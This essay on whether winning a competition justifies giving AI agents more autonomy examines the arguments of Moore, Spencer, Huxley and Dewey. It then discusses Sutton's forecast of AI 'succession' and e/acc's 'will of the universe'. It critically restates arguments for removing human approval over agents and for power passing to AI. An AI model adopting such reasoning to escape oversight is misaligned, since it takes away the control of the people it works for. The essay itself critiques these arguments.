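# Does competitive success justify giving AI agents more autonomy? The appeal to nature and its limits

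## What does the argument from competitive success claim?

The argument from competitive success is the inference that an AI system should get more resources, more freedom or more power to decide because it has beaten its rivals. It usually concerns AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or moving money, rather than only answering questions. The argument relies on an idea about optimisation pressure, meaning any process that repeatedly keeps or strengthens what scores well, such as training, benchmark competitions or markets. On this view, if these processes produce the strongest systems, people should let those systems get on with the work. Writers in the nineteenth century drew similar conclusions about human society from the struggle for existence. Such views are called "social Darwinism", mostly by critics, and the philosophical objections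 to them are also relevant to the AI version.

Suppose a company wants software to handle its supplier invoices. It tests ten agents on a thousand old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows, and Agent 7 correctly processes the most invoices in an hour. Until now, a clerk has had to approve every payment. The finance manager proposes letting Agent 7 make payments without that approval. When a colleague asks why, the manager says only that Agent 7 won the test.

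The proposal isn't stupid. Somebody or something has to pay the invoices, Agent 7 did better than nine alternatives, and the clerk's time costs money. The trouble is with the reason. Written out, it runs:

1. Optimisation pressure keeps the strongest systems.
2. It kept this system.
3. So people should empower this system.

### Validity, soundness and the word "should"

Logicians ask whether an argument like this is valid and whether it is sound. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion. For example, the argument "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; therefore, all toasters are time-travel devices"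 is valid but unsound, because its premises are false.

The manager's argument is invalid because its premises can be true while its conclusion is false. Even if the trial was fair and Agent 7 outscored the others, all ten agents might pay a forged invoice whenever the forgery is tidy. Some agent will rank first however poor the field is. An argument of the same form would conclude that a hospital should let a strain of bacteria spread through the ward because the strain survived a course of antibiotics, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

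The argument can also go wrong in a smaller way, because "keeps the strongest" might mean that all the strongest systems survive or that only the strongest do. If it means "all", we can't conclude that a particular survivor is among the strongest, just as we can't conclude that the Earth is a basketball from the fact that all basketballs are round and so is the Earth (this example is also from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The company's trial avoids this problem because the company kept only one agent and chose it for its score. The ambiguity can matter in a market, where a product may survive because of a long contract or a good sales team.

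The larger gap is that the premises describe what a process does and what it did on one occasion, while "should" first appears in the conclusion. David Hume complained in his eighteenth-century *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals did this constantly. They would proceed for a while with "is" and "is not", and then every sentence would have an "ought" in it. "This change is imperceptible", he wrote, and yet of the greatest consequence, because "ought" expresses a new relation, and the writer owes the reader an account of how it could follow from statements of an entirely different kind.

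A defender can add a bridge premise, a statement that links the fact of winning to a conclusion about what people should do. One such premise is "People should empower whatever optimisation pressure keeps." Adding it makes the argument as valid as the one about toasters, and the remaining question is whether the premise, or some more modest replacement, is true. It is only fair to assume that the manager has some such premise in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* recommends reading arguments such as "X is pleasant, therefore X is good" as leaving a premise unstated, rather than as blunders in logic. The charge of invalidity therefore does less damage than people sometimes suppose, because a defender can answer it by stating the missing premise, which others can then dispute.

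A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Perhaps Agent 7 should have payment rights because its errors are rare, small and easy to reverse. That would be a different argument, and the company would have to check whether the claims about errors were true.

### What "strongest" and "empowered" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. The argument from competitive success seems better than it is largely because it uses two words loosely.

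"Strongest" can mean best at the scored task, which in the company's trial is Agent 7. It can also mean best at spreading. Suppose that after the trial most of the company's other departments adopt Agent 4, which came sixth, because it is cheap and writes cheerful summaries. Agent 4 then has the greatest fitness in the sense familiar from biology, the tendency to be kept, copied or spread in a given environment. "Strongest" can also mean best for people, in which case the strongest agent is the one whose use leaves the company, its staff and its suppliers better off. That might be Agent 2, which finished near the bottom because it stops to query every change in a supplier's bank details. One agent could be strongest in all three senses, but anyone claiming this would need to provide evidence for it.

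The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), blamed the same kind of looseness for a fallacy in contemporary moral theories. He wrote that "fittest" suggests "best", which has "a moral flavour". But in nature, he argued, what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), said that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of "the fittest to survive". "Strongest" has at least as much moral flavour as "fittest", and people who build or buy AI systems use "a strong model" as praise.

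"Empowered" is just as loose. Empowering Agent 7 could mean using it more, by sending it more invoices. It could mean supervising it less, which gives it more autonomy because it can do more without a person approving each step or being able to stop it. Or it could mean giving it authority, a right to make decisions that bind other people. An agent can have more of one of these without more of the others. The company could send every invoice through Agent 7 and still have the clerk approve each payment, which would increase its use but leave it with little autonomy. It could also let Agent 7 run unsupervised on a petty-cash account of £200 a month, giving it considerable autonomy over a small amount of work. An agent that sets spending limits for departments has authority over the people in them, even if a director can review each limit afterwards.

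The manager's proposal would increase both Agent 7's use and its autonomy. It may also give Agent 7 some authority, if suppliers and staff have to accept its decisions about whose invoice is payable. An ordinary delegation is a limited and revocable permission to act on someone's behalf, but the manager mentions no ceiling on payments and no circumstances in which the company would take the rights back.

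Philosophers call it equivocation when a word changes meaning partway through an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the stock example of an argument that death is happiness because both are the end of life. "End" means stopping when applied to death and purpose when applied to happiness. The shift is harder to spot in the manager's argument because the second use of "strongest" is in an unstated premise. Written out in full, the argument is that the trial keeps the strongest agent and it kept Agent 7, so Agent 7 is the strongest; people should empower the strongest, so they should empower Agent 7.

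The argument is persuasive only to someone who takes "strongest" to mean "highest-scoring" in the early lines and "best for people" in the later ones. If it means "highest-scoring" throughout, Agent 7 is the strongest, but the unstated premise becomes "people should empower whatever scores highest on a thousand old invoices", and any listener will ask about fraud. If it means "best for people" throughout, the unstated premise is fairly attractive, though it still doesn't imply that the company should drop the clerk. But the claim that the trial keeps the strongest agent is then a guess, because the trial measured only correct invoices per hour. If it means "best at spreading", that claim is close to a truism (a process that keeps what spreads will keep what spreads) and gives no one a reason to hand over payment rights.

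The word "empower" allows a similar shift, from the conclusion people accept to the policy they then sign. The trial is decent evidence that, if the company is going to use one of the ten agents for this job, it should use Agent 7. But a trial that reports only a ranking doesn't show whether a clerk should keep checking payments. That depends on how often Agent 7 errs, how much an error costs, and whether the clerk would catch it. A colleague who agrees to "use the winner" has therefore agreed to much less than the manager is proposing.

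### Four errors that share a neighbourhood

People object to this style of reasoning under several names, which they often treat as interchangeable. The name "naturalistic fallacy" is especially ambiguous. Oliver Curry, in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?* (2006), reports that there are many versions of it, and PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* lists under that name a claim about the definitions of moral words, one about the identity of moral properties and one about inference. It helps to distinguish four things.

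An appeal to nature is the argument that something is good or right because it is natural or results from a natural process. Moore described the underlying belief that Nature may "fix and decide what shall be good", just as it decides what shall exist. One of his examples, from books of his time, is the argument that society ought not to encourage genius because it is abnormal and therefore diseased, when the only fact in the argument is that genius is unusual.

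Agent 7 is artificial, so the label "appeal to nature" may look misplaced. In *Nature*, John Stuart Mill distinguished two main senses of the word. In the wide sense, nature is everything that happens and every power that makes it happen, so "everything which is artificial is natural". A ship, for example, floats by the same laws as an uprooted tree. Agent 7 is natural in this sense, but so are the clerk and the nine agents it beat, and a property they all share is no reason to favour any of them. In the narrow sense, nature is what happens without deliberate human action. The company's trial doesn't qualify, because people picked the invoices and wrote the scoring rule.

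So winning a trial isn't specially natural in either sense, but it can play the same role in the argument that nature does. Mill thought that people who treat nature as a standard believe it gives them an "external criterion" of what they should do, one that no particular person has to defend. A leaderboard or a market can serve that purpose equally well, because the manager can say that nobody chose Agent 7 and that it simply came top. The supposed justification is that an impersonal process produced the result, and it makes little difference whether the competitors were wolves or AI agents. Anyone who still finds the label "appeal to nature" strained can drop it, because the argument lacks the same premise whatever we call it.

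Moore's naturalistic fallacy is a mistake about what "good" means. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of the same book, Moore compared good with yellow. Certain light-vibrations correspond to the yellow we see, but they are not what we mean by "yellow". In the same way, all good things might share another property, such as being pleasant, but it would still be a mistake to conclude that "good" means "pleasant". His test was to ask whether the thing so defined is good. If the question makes sense, the definition has failed. The manager would make this mistake by insisting that "a better agent" simply means "an agent with a higher score". If it did, asking whether a higher-scoring agent is better for us would be as empty as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, and it plainly isn't.

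The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Moore's naturalistic fallacy "very poorly named", because Moore also brought the charge against people who define good as what God commands, and because a false belief about a definition is not a fallacy in the usual sense. It also credits William Frankena with objecting in 1939 that Moore assumed what he needed to prove. Some later naturalists argue that goodness could be identical with a natural property even though the words differ in meaning, much as water turned out to be H2O. These objections don't help the manager, who may never have made Moore's mistake. A person can believe that high scores go along with good service while knowing that the two expressions mean different things.

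The is-ought gap is Hume's point that purely factual premises do not by themselves entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. It applies to far more than appeals to nature. For example, "This company has never checked payments under £50, so it shouldn't start now" draws an "ought" from a fact without mentioning nature or defining anything. Philosophers often call the principle Hume's Law, although Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that the interpretation of Hume's paragraph is controversial. The case against the manager doesn't depend on what Hume meant, because the forged invoices already show that these premises can be true while this conclusion is false.

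"Might makes right" is the claim that superior power itself confers a right to rule. Jean-Jacques Rousseau replied in *The Social Contract* (1762) that force is a physical power and that he failed to see what moral effect it could have. People yield to it out of necessity, or at most out of prudence. If force did create right, he argued, every greater force would inherit the right of the one it overcame, disobedience would be legitimate as soon as a person could get away with it, and the only thing that mattered would be to become the strongest. A right that vanishes when the force fails adds nothing to the force. A traveller stopped by a robber with a pistol at the edge of a wood may have to surrender the purse, but has no duty to hand it over if he could keep it back.

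The manager isn't saying this yet. Perhaps a year later, when Agent 7 runs the whole payments system and nobody on the staff can keep up with it, someone might go further and conclude that the staff should therefore defer to its decisions. By that reasoning, Agent 7 would hold its authority only until some Agent 11 outperformed it. The authority would then pass to Agent 11 without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

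## Why was this reasoning rejected in Social Darwinism?

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) made the best-known Victorian attempt to draw moral conclusions from evolution. He also coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", which Charles Darwin later borrowed. Shapin (2007), in *Man with a Plan*, describes Spencer's 1882 visit as the great event of New York's cultural season and reports that Americans celebrated his books as justifications for laissez-faire capitalism. Spencer's argument was stronger than the claim that winners deserve to win because they won, and his critics gave stronger replies than that claim would have required.

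### What Spencer argued

In 1872 the philosopher James Martineau described the theory of evolution as "survivorship of the better". Spencer replied in *Mr. Martineau On Evolution* that the phrase was Martineau's, not his. He said the law was the survival of whatever is fittest to thrive in its conditions, and that what people would call inferiority often saves a creature. He thought that size, strength and sagacity reduce an animal's fertility, so a species whose way of life doesn't require them does better by losing them and breeding faster. He gave the example of parasites, many of which he described as degraded forms of higher types, and claimed that they had more species than all other animals put together. Spencer, who coined "survival of the fittest", had therefore already published the point that Moore would use against him thirty years later.

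Spencer expected evolution to lead towards cooperation. In *The Evolution of Conduct*, a chapter of his *Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that population growth forces the highest type of being to live increasingly among others of its kind, and that conduct then becomes less "militant" and more "industrial". He concluded that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it stops requiring people to injure one another and relies instead on "co-operation and mutual aid". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer*, his sociology described a similar change. He thought that crowding first drove small groups into war, which favoured societies under tight political control. The larger societies that emerged began to trade, and he expected those that best protected life, liberty and property to gradually replace the others. By the end of his life he was much less confident that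 these societies would avoid war.

Spencer judged conduct by the pleasure it produced. Life is good or bad, he wrote, according to whether it brings "a surplus of agreeable feeling". He told John Stuart Mill in a letter that happiness was the ultimate end, but that moral science should deduce from "the laws of life" which kinds of action tend to produce it, and that people should then follow the resulting rules without estimating happiness each time. So Spencer did have a bridge premise, which was that evolved conduct was better because it made for happier lives.

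The popular picture of Spencer has some basis. In *The Sins of Legislators* (1884), he argued that animal species survive by two opposite rules. Parents give most to the offspring that can do least, while adults benefit in proportion to merit, by which he meant the ability to get food, find shelter and escape enemies. He claimed that a species would decay if it applied the first rule to its adults, and that a society would decay if its government did so. He then quoted his own *Social Statics* (1851), which called the poverty of the incapable, the starvation of the idle and the shouldering aside of the weak "the decrees of a large, far-seeing benevolence". He asked readers not to hold him to the suggestion that nature has a purpose, but said that a third of a century had only strengthened the position. He opposed state aid but accepted private charity, and thought that careful givers would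 mostly help "the unfortunate worthy".

"Merit" changes meaning in that chapter, much as "strongest" did in the finance manager's argument. Among animals it means the ability to survive. When Spencer turns to people, he writes of "superior" and "inferior" members of society, and of a justice that gives each person what demand proves their labour to be worth. But the parasites he discusses thrive without being superior in any way that people value. He needed evidence that those who do well in open competition also have, or bring about, the happiest lives. He makes a similar claim in the 1851 passage, where he warns that misplaced sympathy fills the world "with those to whom life will bring most pain". This factual claim about the poor is doubtful, because a person who loses a job to a new machine can still be capable of enjoying life.

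Scholars disagree about whether to call Spencer a Social Darwinist. The Stanford entry says people do so "quite wrongly". It blames Moore and the historian Richard Hofstadter for the caricature, and notes that Spencer needn't have meant what the industrialist Andrew Carnegie took from him. *Will the Real Herbert Spencer Please Stand Up?*, a partisan defence published by Libertarianism.org, adds that Spencer developed his theory of evolution before Darwin published, and believed that acquired traits are inherited. It also quotes his attacks on English commerce, whose rule he thought was "cheat or be cheated", and on the American "adoration of mere success". Roderick Long, quoted by the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, reads the "far-seeing benevolence" line as praise for what past selection had produced rather than a wish to see the unfit weeded out.

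These defences work against the cruder charges, since Spencer opposed slavery and imperial conquest and didn't worship force. They work less well against the 1851 passage, which looks forward to a happier humanity but is also about people who were going hungry at the time. The Stanford entry attributes his "sometimes nasty social Darwinist rhetoric" to the anti-socialist polemics of 1884, but the harshest lines date from 1851. If "Social Darwinism" means drawing political conclusions from the struggle for existence, the label fits him.

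### The step that Moore found missing

Moore discussed Spencer in sections 29 to 34 of *Principia Ethica*, in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics*. His target, set out in section 29, was the doctrine that the course of evolution shows us the direction in which we are developing and "thereby and for that reason" the direction in which we ought to develop. He chose Spencer as the best-known example, though he admitted that the French writer Guyau was a clearer one. He also admitted that he was unsure whether Spencer thought that nature sets an increase of life as our goal, that such an increase is merely a sign of good conduct, or that pleasure is the only good. His discussion was therefore more careful than the flat accusation people often remember, that Spencer confused "good" with "evolved".

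In section 30, Moore separated Darwin's theory from the praise that had become attached to it. Some varieties are better able to endure cold, find food, escape predators or attract mates, so fewer of them die, and their growing numbers may drive others to extinction. People found it natural to describe this as the higher replacing the lower, and some supposed that Europeans were outliving native North Americans because Europeans were higher. Moore remarked that "We can kill them more easily than they can kill us", which doesn't show that Europeans are higher. If the earth gradually cooled, Darwin's theory would explain equally well how a species that we think "infinitely lower" came to survive us. Moore therefore said that the fittest are merely the fittest to survive, since a theory of what causes survival doesn't establish whether the result is good.

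In Section 31, Moore examined Spencer's conclusion that cooperative conduct has ethical sanction and traced the argument for it back through two chapters. Spencer argues there at length that certain kinds of conduct are more evolved. He concludes that these kinds of conduct are better, and presents this as a "corollary" and as one of the "implications of the Evolution-Hypothesis". Moore looked for an argument that more evolved conduct is better and found none. He allowed that it might be true, but objected that Spencer had left out "the most essential step" without any warning. The finance manager leaves out the same step by reporting that Agent 7 came first and then treating the case for payment rights as complete.

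Moore explained the omission by supposing that Spencer must have been influenced by the idea that "better" means "more evolved". This explanation is the weaker part of his criticism, because it is a guess about Spencer's thinking, and Spencer's argument lacks a step whatever the reason. The Stanford entry objects that Moore concluded "erroneously" that Spencer committed the naturalistic fallacy. But Moore hedged the charge, writing that we cannot take it as Spencer's definite view that "better" means nothing but "more evolved", and that the view Spencer "most emphatically recommends" elsewhere is different.

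That view is hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and Moore examined it in sections 32 and 33. Spencer thought two conditions were enough to show that more evolved conduct is better: it produces more life, and life contains more pleasure than pain. Moore replied that these conditions aren't enough for a hedonist. As an invented example, suppose one way of living supports 1,000 people with one unit of net pleasure each, and another supports 100 people with twenty units each. The first supports ten times as much life but yields only 1,000 units of pleasure, while the second yields 2,000. A hedonist has to prefer the second, although it is less evolved by Spencer's measure. If Spencer still preferred the first, he must have valued quantity of life for its own sake, and he needed to justify that. Otherwise, he would have to prove that the more evolved is always,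 on the whole, the pleasanter, which Moore called an "extremely difficult generalisation".

Spencer himself had lost some confidence in the project. Merz reports in *Of the Good* that Spencer admitted evolution had not given ethics the results he had hoped for. In the preface to an 1893 volume, Spencer explained that human beings and their societies were too complex for the subject to yield definite conclusions throughout. He conceded only that the details were hard to work out, not that his argument had skipped a step.

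### Three views that Moore allowed

Moore thought evolution could be relevant to ethics. In section 34 he described three views of the connection that involve no fallacy, though each needs further argument.

Someone may believe that evolution has been progress and that more evolved things are on the whole better. To get any guidance from this belief, they would have to find out which changes were improvements, because a process can be progress on the whole while making some things worse. Moore expected this investigation to be "long and painful". He also pointed out that "evolution has been progress" is itself an ethical judgment, which depends on judgments about the particular changes and so can't be used to prove them. Similarly, someone who thinks that each year's AI agents are better than the last year's may well be right, but they can't infer from this that the newest agent's habit of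 paying without asking is an improvement.

Someone could also hold that being more evolved is a criterion of being better. By "criterion" Moore meant a sign that reliably accompanies goodness but does not make a thing good. He took this to be Spencer's main view, with pleasure as the good and evolution as the best guide to getting it. A defender of this view has to establish what is good, and then show that being more evolved goes along with it. Moore believed there were many goods, so the second task would mean relating "two highly complicated sets of data". He added that anyone who had already worked out what was good, and how good, would be very unlikely to need evolution as a guide.

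That last remark seems too quick, because a sign can be useful even after we have settled what it is a sign of. A doctor who knows what health is still takes a patient's temperature, because that is easier than a full examination. But doctors rely on thermometers because people have compared temperatures with illnesses many times. Spencer had no similar record of degrees of evolution and amounts of pleasure, and it's hard to imagine how anyone would have collected one.

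The most modest of the three views is that studying evolution can help us discover what is attainable and by what means, but not which results would be best. Moore said that nobody could deny this "humble, ancillary bearing", but that writers seldom confined themselves to it. Anyone who does must get the goal from somewhere else and show that the means will work in the conditions at hand. For example, a plant breeder who understands selection can turn a wild plant into a useful vegetable, but the reason for wanting vegetables doesn't come from the theory of selection.

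Moore reserved the name "Evolutionistic Ethics" for the remaining view, that the direction of evolution is by itself enough reason for people to go the same way. He thought its appeal came from a double confusion. People respect the development from lower to higher because they take it for a law of nature, and they respect laws of nature partly because they imagine that this desirable process is one of them. But the development isn't a law, because it happened only over a certain period and depended on the conditions at the start. Natural selection is a law in his sense, a statement of what will follow from given conditions, and under different conditions it would lead to decline or to human extinction. Later philosophers disputed Moore's theory of what "good" means, but this objection doesn't depend on that theory and applies to anyone who assumes that a past trend must continue.

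### Huxley's lecture and his garden

Huxley had attacked the same doctrine ten years before Moore, in his Romanes Lecture of 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral feelings had evolved too, so "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Henry Sidgwick had made the point more generally in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice* (1876). He argued that every moral principle anyone has held must have developed out of something earlier, so the fact that a principle developed is no reason to prefer it to another.

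Huxley then argued that the qualities which win a struggle can become defects once it is over. Early humans succeeded by seizing what they could and keeping it, through cunning, curiosity, sociability and a ferocity they shared with "the ape and the tiger". Once people formed organised societies, these qualities began to do harm. Civilised people call the ape and tiger impulses sins, and in extreme cases they try to end "the survival of the fittest of former days by axe and rope". Huxley claimed that goodness demands conduct opposed "in all respects" to the conduct that wins the struggle for existence. It requires people to restrain themselves and help their rivals, and it aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He concluded that society makes moral progress by combating the natural process rather than copying it.

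Huxley directed this argument against what he called the "fanatical individualism" of his time. His quarrel with Spencer was partly personal. According to the Libertarianism.org essay, Spencer ended a friendship of some forty years after Huxley wrote that Spencerian individualists would leave a poor man to starve. Spencer protested that he had defended private charity for nearly half a century, and the passages he reprinted in 1884 support his claim.

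Within months, the writer Leslie Stephen objected in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893) that Huxley had made nature seem too bloodthirsty. If the wolves ate all the sheep and the sheep ate all the grass, he observed, none of them would be left. He argued that species depend on one another even as they compete, and that no young bird would grow up unless a parent took risks for it. He saw morality as a continuation of this natural process, because it extends existing cooperation to more people and makes it conscious.

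Huxley answered critics of this kind in the *Prolegomena*, an introduction he added in 1894. He agreed that human beings and everything they make are part of nature, but argued that parts of nature can still oppose each other. When a man tries to snap a piece of string, his two arms pull against each other even though they draw their energy from the same source.

His main illustration was a garden. A few years earlier, someone had walled off a patch of the countryside near his house, cleared the native plants and put in others. The wild plants had to adapt to the conditions there, but a gardener changes the conditions to suit the plants, by giving each one space and food and protecting it from frost. Selection continues inside the wall, but the gardener does the selecting, guided by "an ideal of utility or beauty". People turned wild kale into cabbage this way. If the gardener stops working,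 weeds will take over because they are the fittest plants for an untended plot, but that doesn't make them better than cabbages for someone who wanted cabbages.

Huxley's garden shows that selection differs from struggle, because people can select for a purpose. A company's trial of ten agents is more like the garden than the open countryside, since somebody decides what counts as success. But the moral question then is whether the gardener's purpose is good, and it can be appalling. Huxley extended the analogy to English colonists in Tasmania, imagining an administrator who secures the colony by "extirpating and excluding the native rivals, whether men, beasts, or plants". The reasons he then gave against letting anyone play this role concern the colonists. No one, he said, could look at a hundred children under fourteen and pick out the future good citizens, and people who grew used to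 discarding the weak would lose the sympathy that holds a society together. Those are good reasons, but the native people had a more urgent one, because the administrator would kill them or drive them out.

Huxley also thought that rivalry for wealth and position benefits society in so far as it gives influence to people who have energy, intellect and persistence and are "not devoid of sympathetic humanity". He didn't assume that it always does this, and complained about artificial arrangements that keep "fools and knaves" at the top.

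### Dewey's reply

The American philosopher John Dewey answered Huxley in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*. Dewey thought the garden was a good illustration but that Huxley had misread it. In Dewey's reading, the gardener uses one part of nature, such as water or a plant from elsewhere, to change another part, so he isn't at war with nature. Huxley had contrasted the people who are fittest "in respect of the whole of the conditions" with those who are ethically best. Dewey granted that the fittest for a limited part of an environment may be far from the best. But he argued that the whole of the conditions now includes "the existing social structure with all the habits, demands, and ideals" found in it. Judged against all of that, he wrote, the fittest are the best, and "the unfit is practically the anti-social."

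Dewey tested this on the popular belief that a rigorous struggle for existence would destroy the weak and the sick. If an early tribe considered killing its feeble members to fight better, its leader might argue that sparing them would make the tribe stronger in war. Looking after the helpless teaches people to plan ahead and save, and it creates a loyalty that would defeat any tribe without such habits. Dewey also thought that selection still operates in society, mostly without killing anyone, because education and public opinion encourage some kinds of action and suppress others within a single lifetime. He added that fitness includes readiness for changing conditions, so someone adapted only to the present "is sure to go under".

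Much of this criticism of Huxley succeeds. Huxley had said that what is fittest depends on the conditions, so he wasn't entitled to say that goodness opposes success in all respects. Ruthlessness wins in some settings but gets people sacked or imprisoned in others. This is encouraging, because people who can change the conditions can make decent conduct advantageous. Dewey's argument is also useful to the finance manager, because a test on a thousand old invoices covers only a small part of Agent 7's environment. A better trial would include suppliers, auditors, the law and the frauds that criminals will try next year.

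Dewey wanted more than this, however. He wrote that "the only standard we have of the best" is the discovery of what maintains the social conditions "in their integrity". This standard fails when the conditions are unjust. To explain Spencer, the Libertarianism.org essay describes a society that executes redheads, where the fittest redheads are the ones who dye their hair. The example is awkward for Dewey because it shows what fitness is but gives no reason to approve of the executions. Likewise, in a slave-owning society, the habits, demands and most of the respectable ideals favour the overseer, and the neighbours call the abolitionist anti-social.

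Dewey could reply that the whole environment also includes the ideals of the abolitionist and the slaves. It does, but those ideals conflict with the slave-owners', so he needs a way to decide which count for more. If the ideals that prevail count for more, the overseer is the fittest and therefore the best. If the just ideals count for more, Dewey is relying on a standard of justice that he didn't get from fitness.

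Dewey also appeals to the future. A society built on slavery may not last, and someone fitted only to it may fail when it falls. But this supports the abolitionist only if the change will be for the better. A person who correctly foresees a dictatorship and joins the party early has also adapted very well to anticipated change. Dewey plainly admired reformers, and described a man who gives up his comforts, and "for the time being" even social approval, to obtain "some needed reform". But in calling the reform "needed" he already makes a moral judgment, and in saying "for the time being" he assumes that approval will return, though some reformers who may have been right die unpopular and on the losing side.

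The tribal leader's speech has the same weakness. Dewey said that sparing the feeble would "pay in the struggle for existence as well as be morally commendable". His "as well as" treats the practical benefit and the moral merit as separate, but the speech proves only the practical benefit. If the tribe faced an enemy against whom foresight and loyalty were useless, the leader's argument for sparing the old and the sick would fail, but killing them would be just as wrong.

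So a wider test wouldn't be enough to justify the manager's proposal either. Suppose the company has for years improved its cash flow by paying its smallest suppliers late, and Agent 7 turns out to be good at finding reasons to query their invoices. The managers are pleased, the auditors find nothing illegal, and the suppliers stop complaining because they can't afford to lose the contract. Agent 7 then fits its whole environment very well, even though the company still pays these suppliers late.

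## Who argues this way about AI, and does inevitability help their case?

The finance manager draws a conclusion about one agent from one test. The best-known people who reason from success to power in AI start from the history of life or the laws of physics. They also claim, as the manager didn't, that AI systems will end up with the power whatever anyone thinks of it. If so, it can seem pointless to ask whether anyone should give it to them.

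### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he argued that power will inevitably pass to AI, or to humans whose abilities AI has extended. He calls this "succession", and reaches it in four steps:

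1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, so there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

The first step matters because a united humanity might decide to stop the research. Without that unity, somebody will carry on, and the other steps follow in turn.

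Sutton didn't argue for the fourth step separately. It is somewhat plausible, since gorillas are stronger than people yet depend on them for survival, but the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Also, gorillas never gave humans anything, whereas an AI agent gets its bank login, at least at first, from a person who decides to hand it over. So if the fourth step comes true, it will be partly because thousands of finance managers dropped their clerks. Managers who cite the forecast as a reason to drop their clerks are using a prediction about what managers will do to decide what they should do.

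Sutton attached caveats that people who quote him sometimes leave out. He said that succession could turn out well or badly, and that it is "our choice" whether to regard AI systems as our offspring and celebrate what they achieve, or to regard them with horror. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, much as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values. But he added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point.

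It is also awkward for him to call succession both voluntary and inevitable, because a change that people can refuse isn't inevitable, at least for them and for now. Perhaps he means that succession is certain in the long run and that people should be free to choose how they take part. That position is coherent, but it doesn't justify an agent whose owner has decided that nobody may stop it.

### Where "will" becomes "should"

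All four of Sutton's steps describe what is or will be the case. His advice comes just after them in the interview, when he says "I do encourage people to think positively about it", and the reasons he gives don't depend on inevitability. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he thinks building a mind would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also sees it as the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. Living things, he says, copy themselves without understanding how they work, while we will understand the intelligences we design and so be able to change them. And he thinks humanity's record so far is poor enough to make change welcome.

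People can accept or reject these reasons on their merits. Patel accepted all four steps of the forecast but still declined the advice. He said that if he had lived in Russia in the 1900s, he would have agreed that the tsar was governing badly, but wanted to know what kind of change was on offer before "signing on the dotted line". Sutton replied that we should try to make the future good but recognise the limits of our control, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve the way we want.

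Elsewhere Sutton has put the forecast and the advice much closer together. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he wrote that one can see AI as the universe's next big step, and an inevitable one, "in which case it should be embraced". He moves from the prediction to the recommendation without saying whether the outcome would be good. The abstract is short, and he may well have given other reasons in the talk. But he used the same order in Shanghai the previous September, when, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he set out the four steps and then said "We should embrace it".

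The missing premise would have to be something like "People should embrace whatever is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe." In a few billion years the Sun will swell and make the Earth uninhabitable. That step is inevitable, but nobody thinks we should take pride in it. A defender might answer that the death of a planet isn't "development". But then "development" must mean change for the better, and the dispute is about whether AI would be one, the same trouble Spencer's readers had with "evolved".

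"Embrace" is also ambiguous, since it can describe an attitude or a policy. A man with an incurable illness may be wise to accept his death, but his doctor has no reason to hasten it. Sutton introduced his advice in the interview by asking how we should "feel" about succession, which suggests that he meant an attitude. But he also recommends policies. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good" at a lecture in Singapore and urged his audience to resist calls for centralised control. According to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of 'centralized control of AI'*, he includes among these calls proposals to pause development, impose safety requirements or restrict computing power.

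The first step in Sutton's forecast is that humanity has no way to act together, but he also advises people to resist several arrangements that might let it do so. He argues that central authorities abuse their power and that cooperation is the source of everything good, and he may be right. But the more the first step depends on people following his advice, the less it shows that they have no alternative.

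### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement to speed up technological progress, especially in AI. Its name is a reply to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Many of the people who worry about AI came from that movement. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", founded e/acc and now runs a company that makes a new kind of computer chip. He and a collaborator set out the movement's theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022).

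The theory starts from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter can rearrange itself when energy flows through it. Verdon and his collaborator take this work to show that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into more entropy, or disorder. In their view, evolution is a special case of this principle, because living things do this and living things that copy themselves do more of it. Intelligence helps organisms find more energy. States and companies are "meta-organisms" made of many agents, and they compete for resources too. Because capitalism moves resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation, they also call it "a form of intelligence".

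So far the theory is descriptive, though very ambitious, since it uses the physics of small systems to explain stock markets. It turns into advice with the statement that e/acc aims "to not only acknowledge the existence" of this principle but also to help it accelerate. Later, the notes describe following the principle as following the "will of the universe".

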